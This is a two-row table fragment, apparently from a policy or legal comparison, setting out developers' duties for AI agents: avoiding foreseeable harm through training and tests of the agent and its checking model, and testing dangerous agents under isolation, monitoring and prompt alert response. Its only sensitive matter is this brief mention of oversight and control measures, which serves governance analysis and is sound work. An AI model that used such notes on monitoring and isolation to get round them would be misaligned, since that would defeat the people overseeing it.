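| Duty to avoid foreseeable harm | Depends on developers for prevention | A court, after the harm | Training and tests, for the agent and for any model that checks it |
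| Precautions when a developer tests dangerous agents | Depends on developers | A regulator with access to the company | Isolation, monitoring and a prompt response to alerts |
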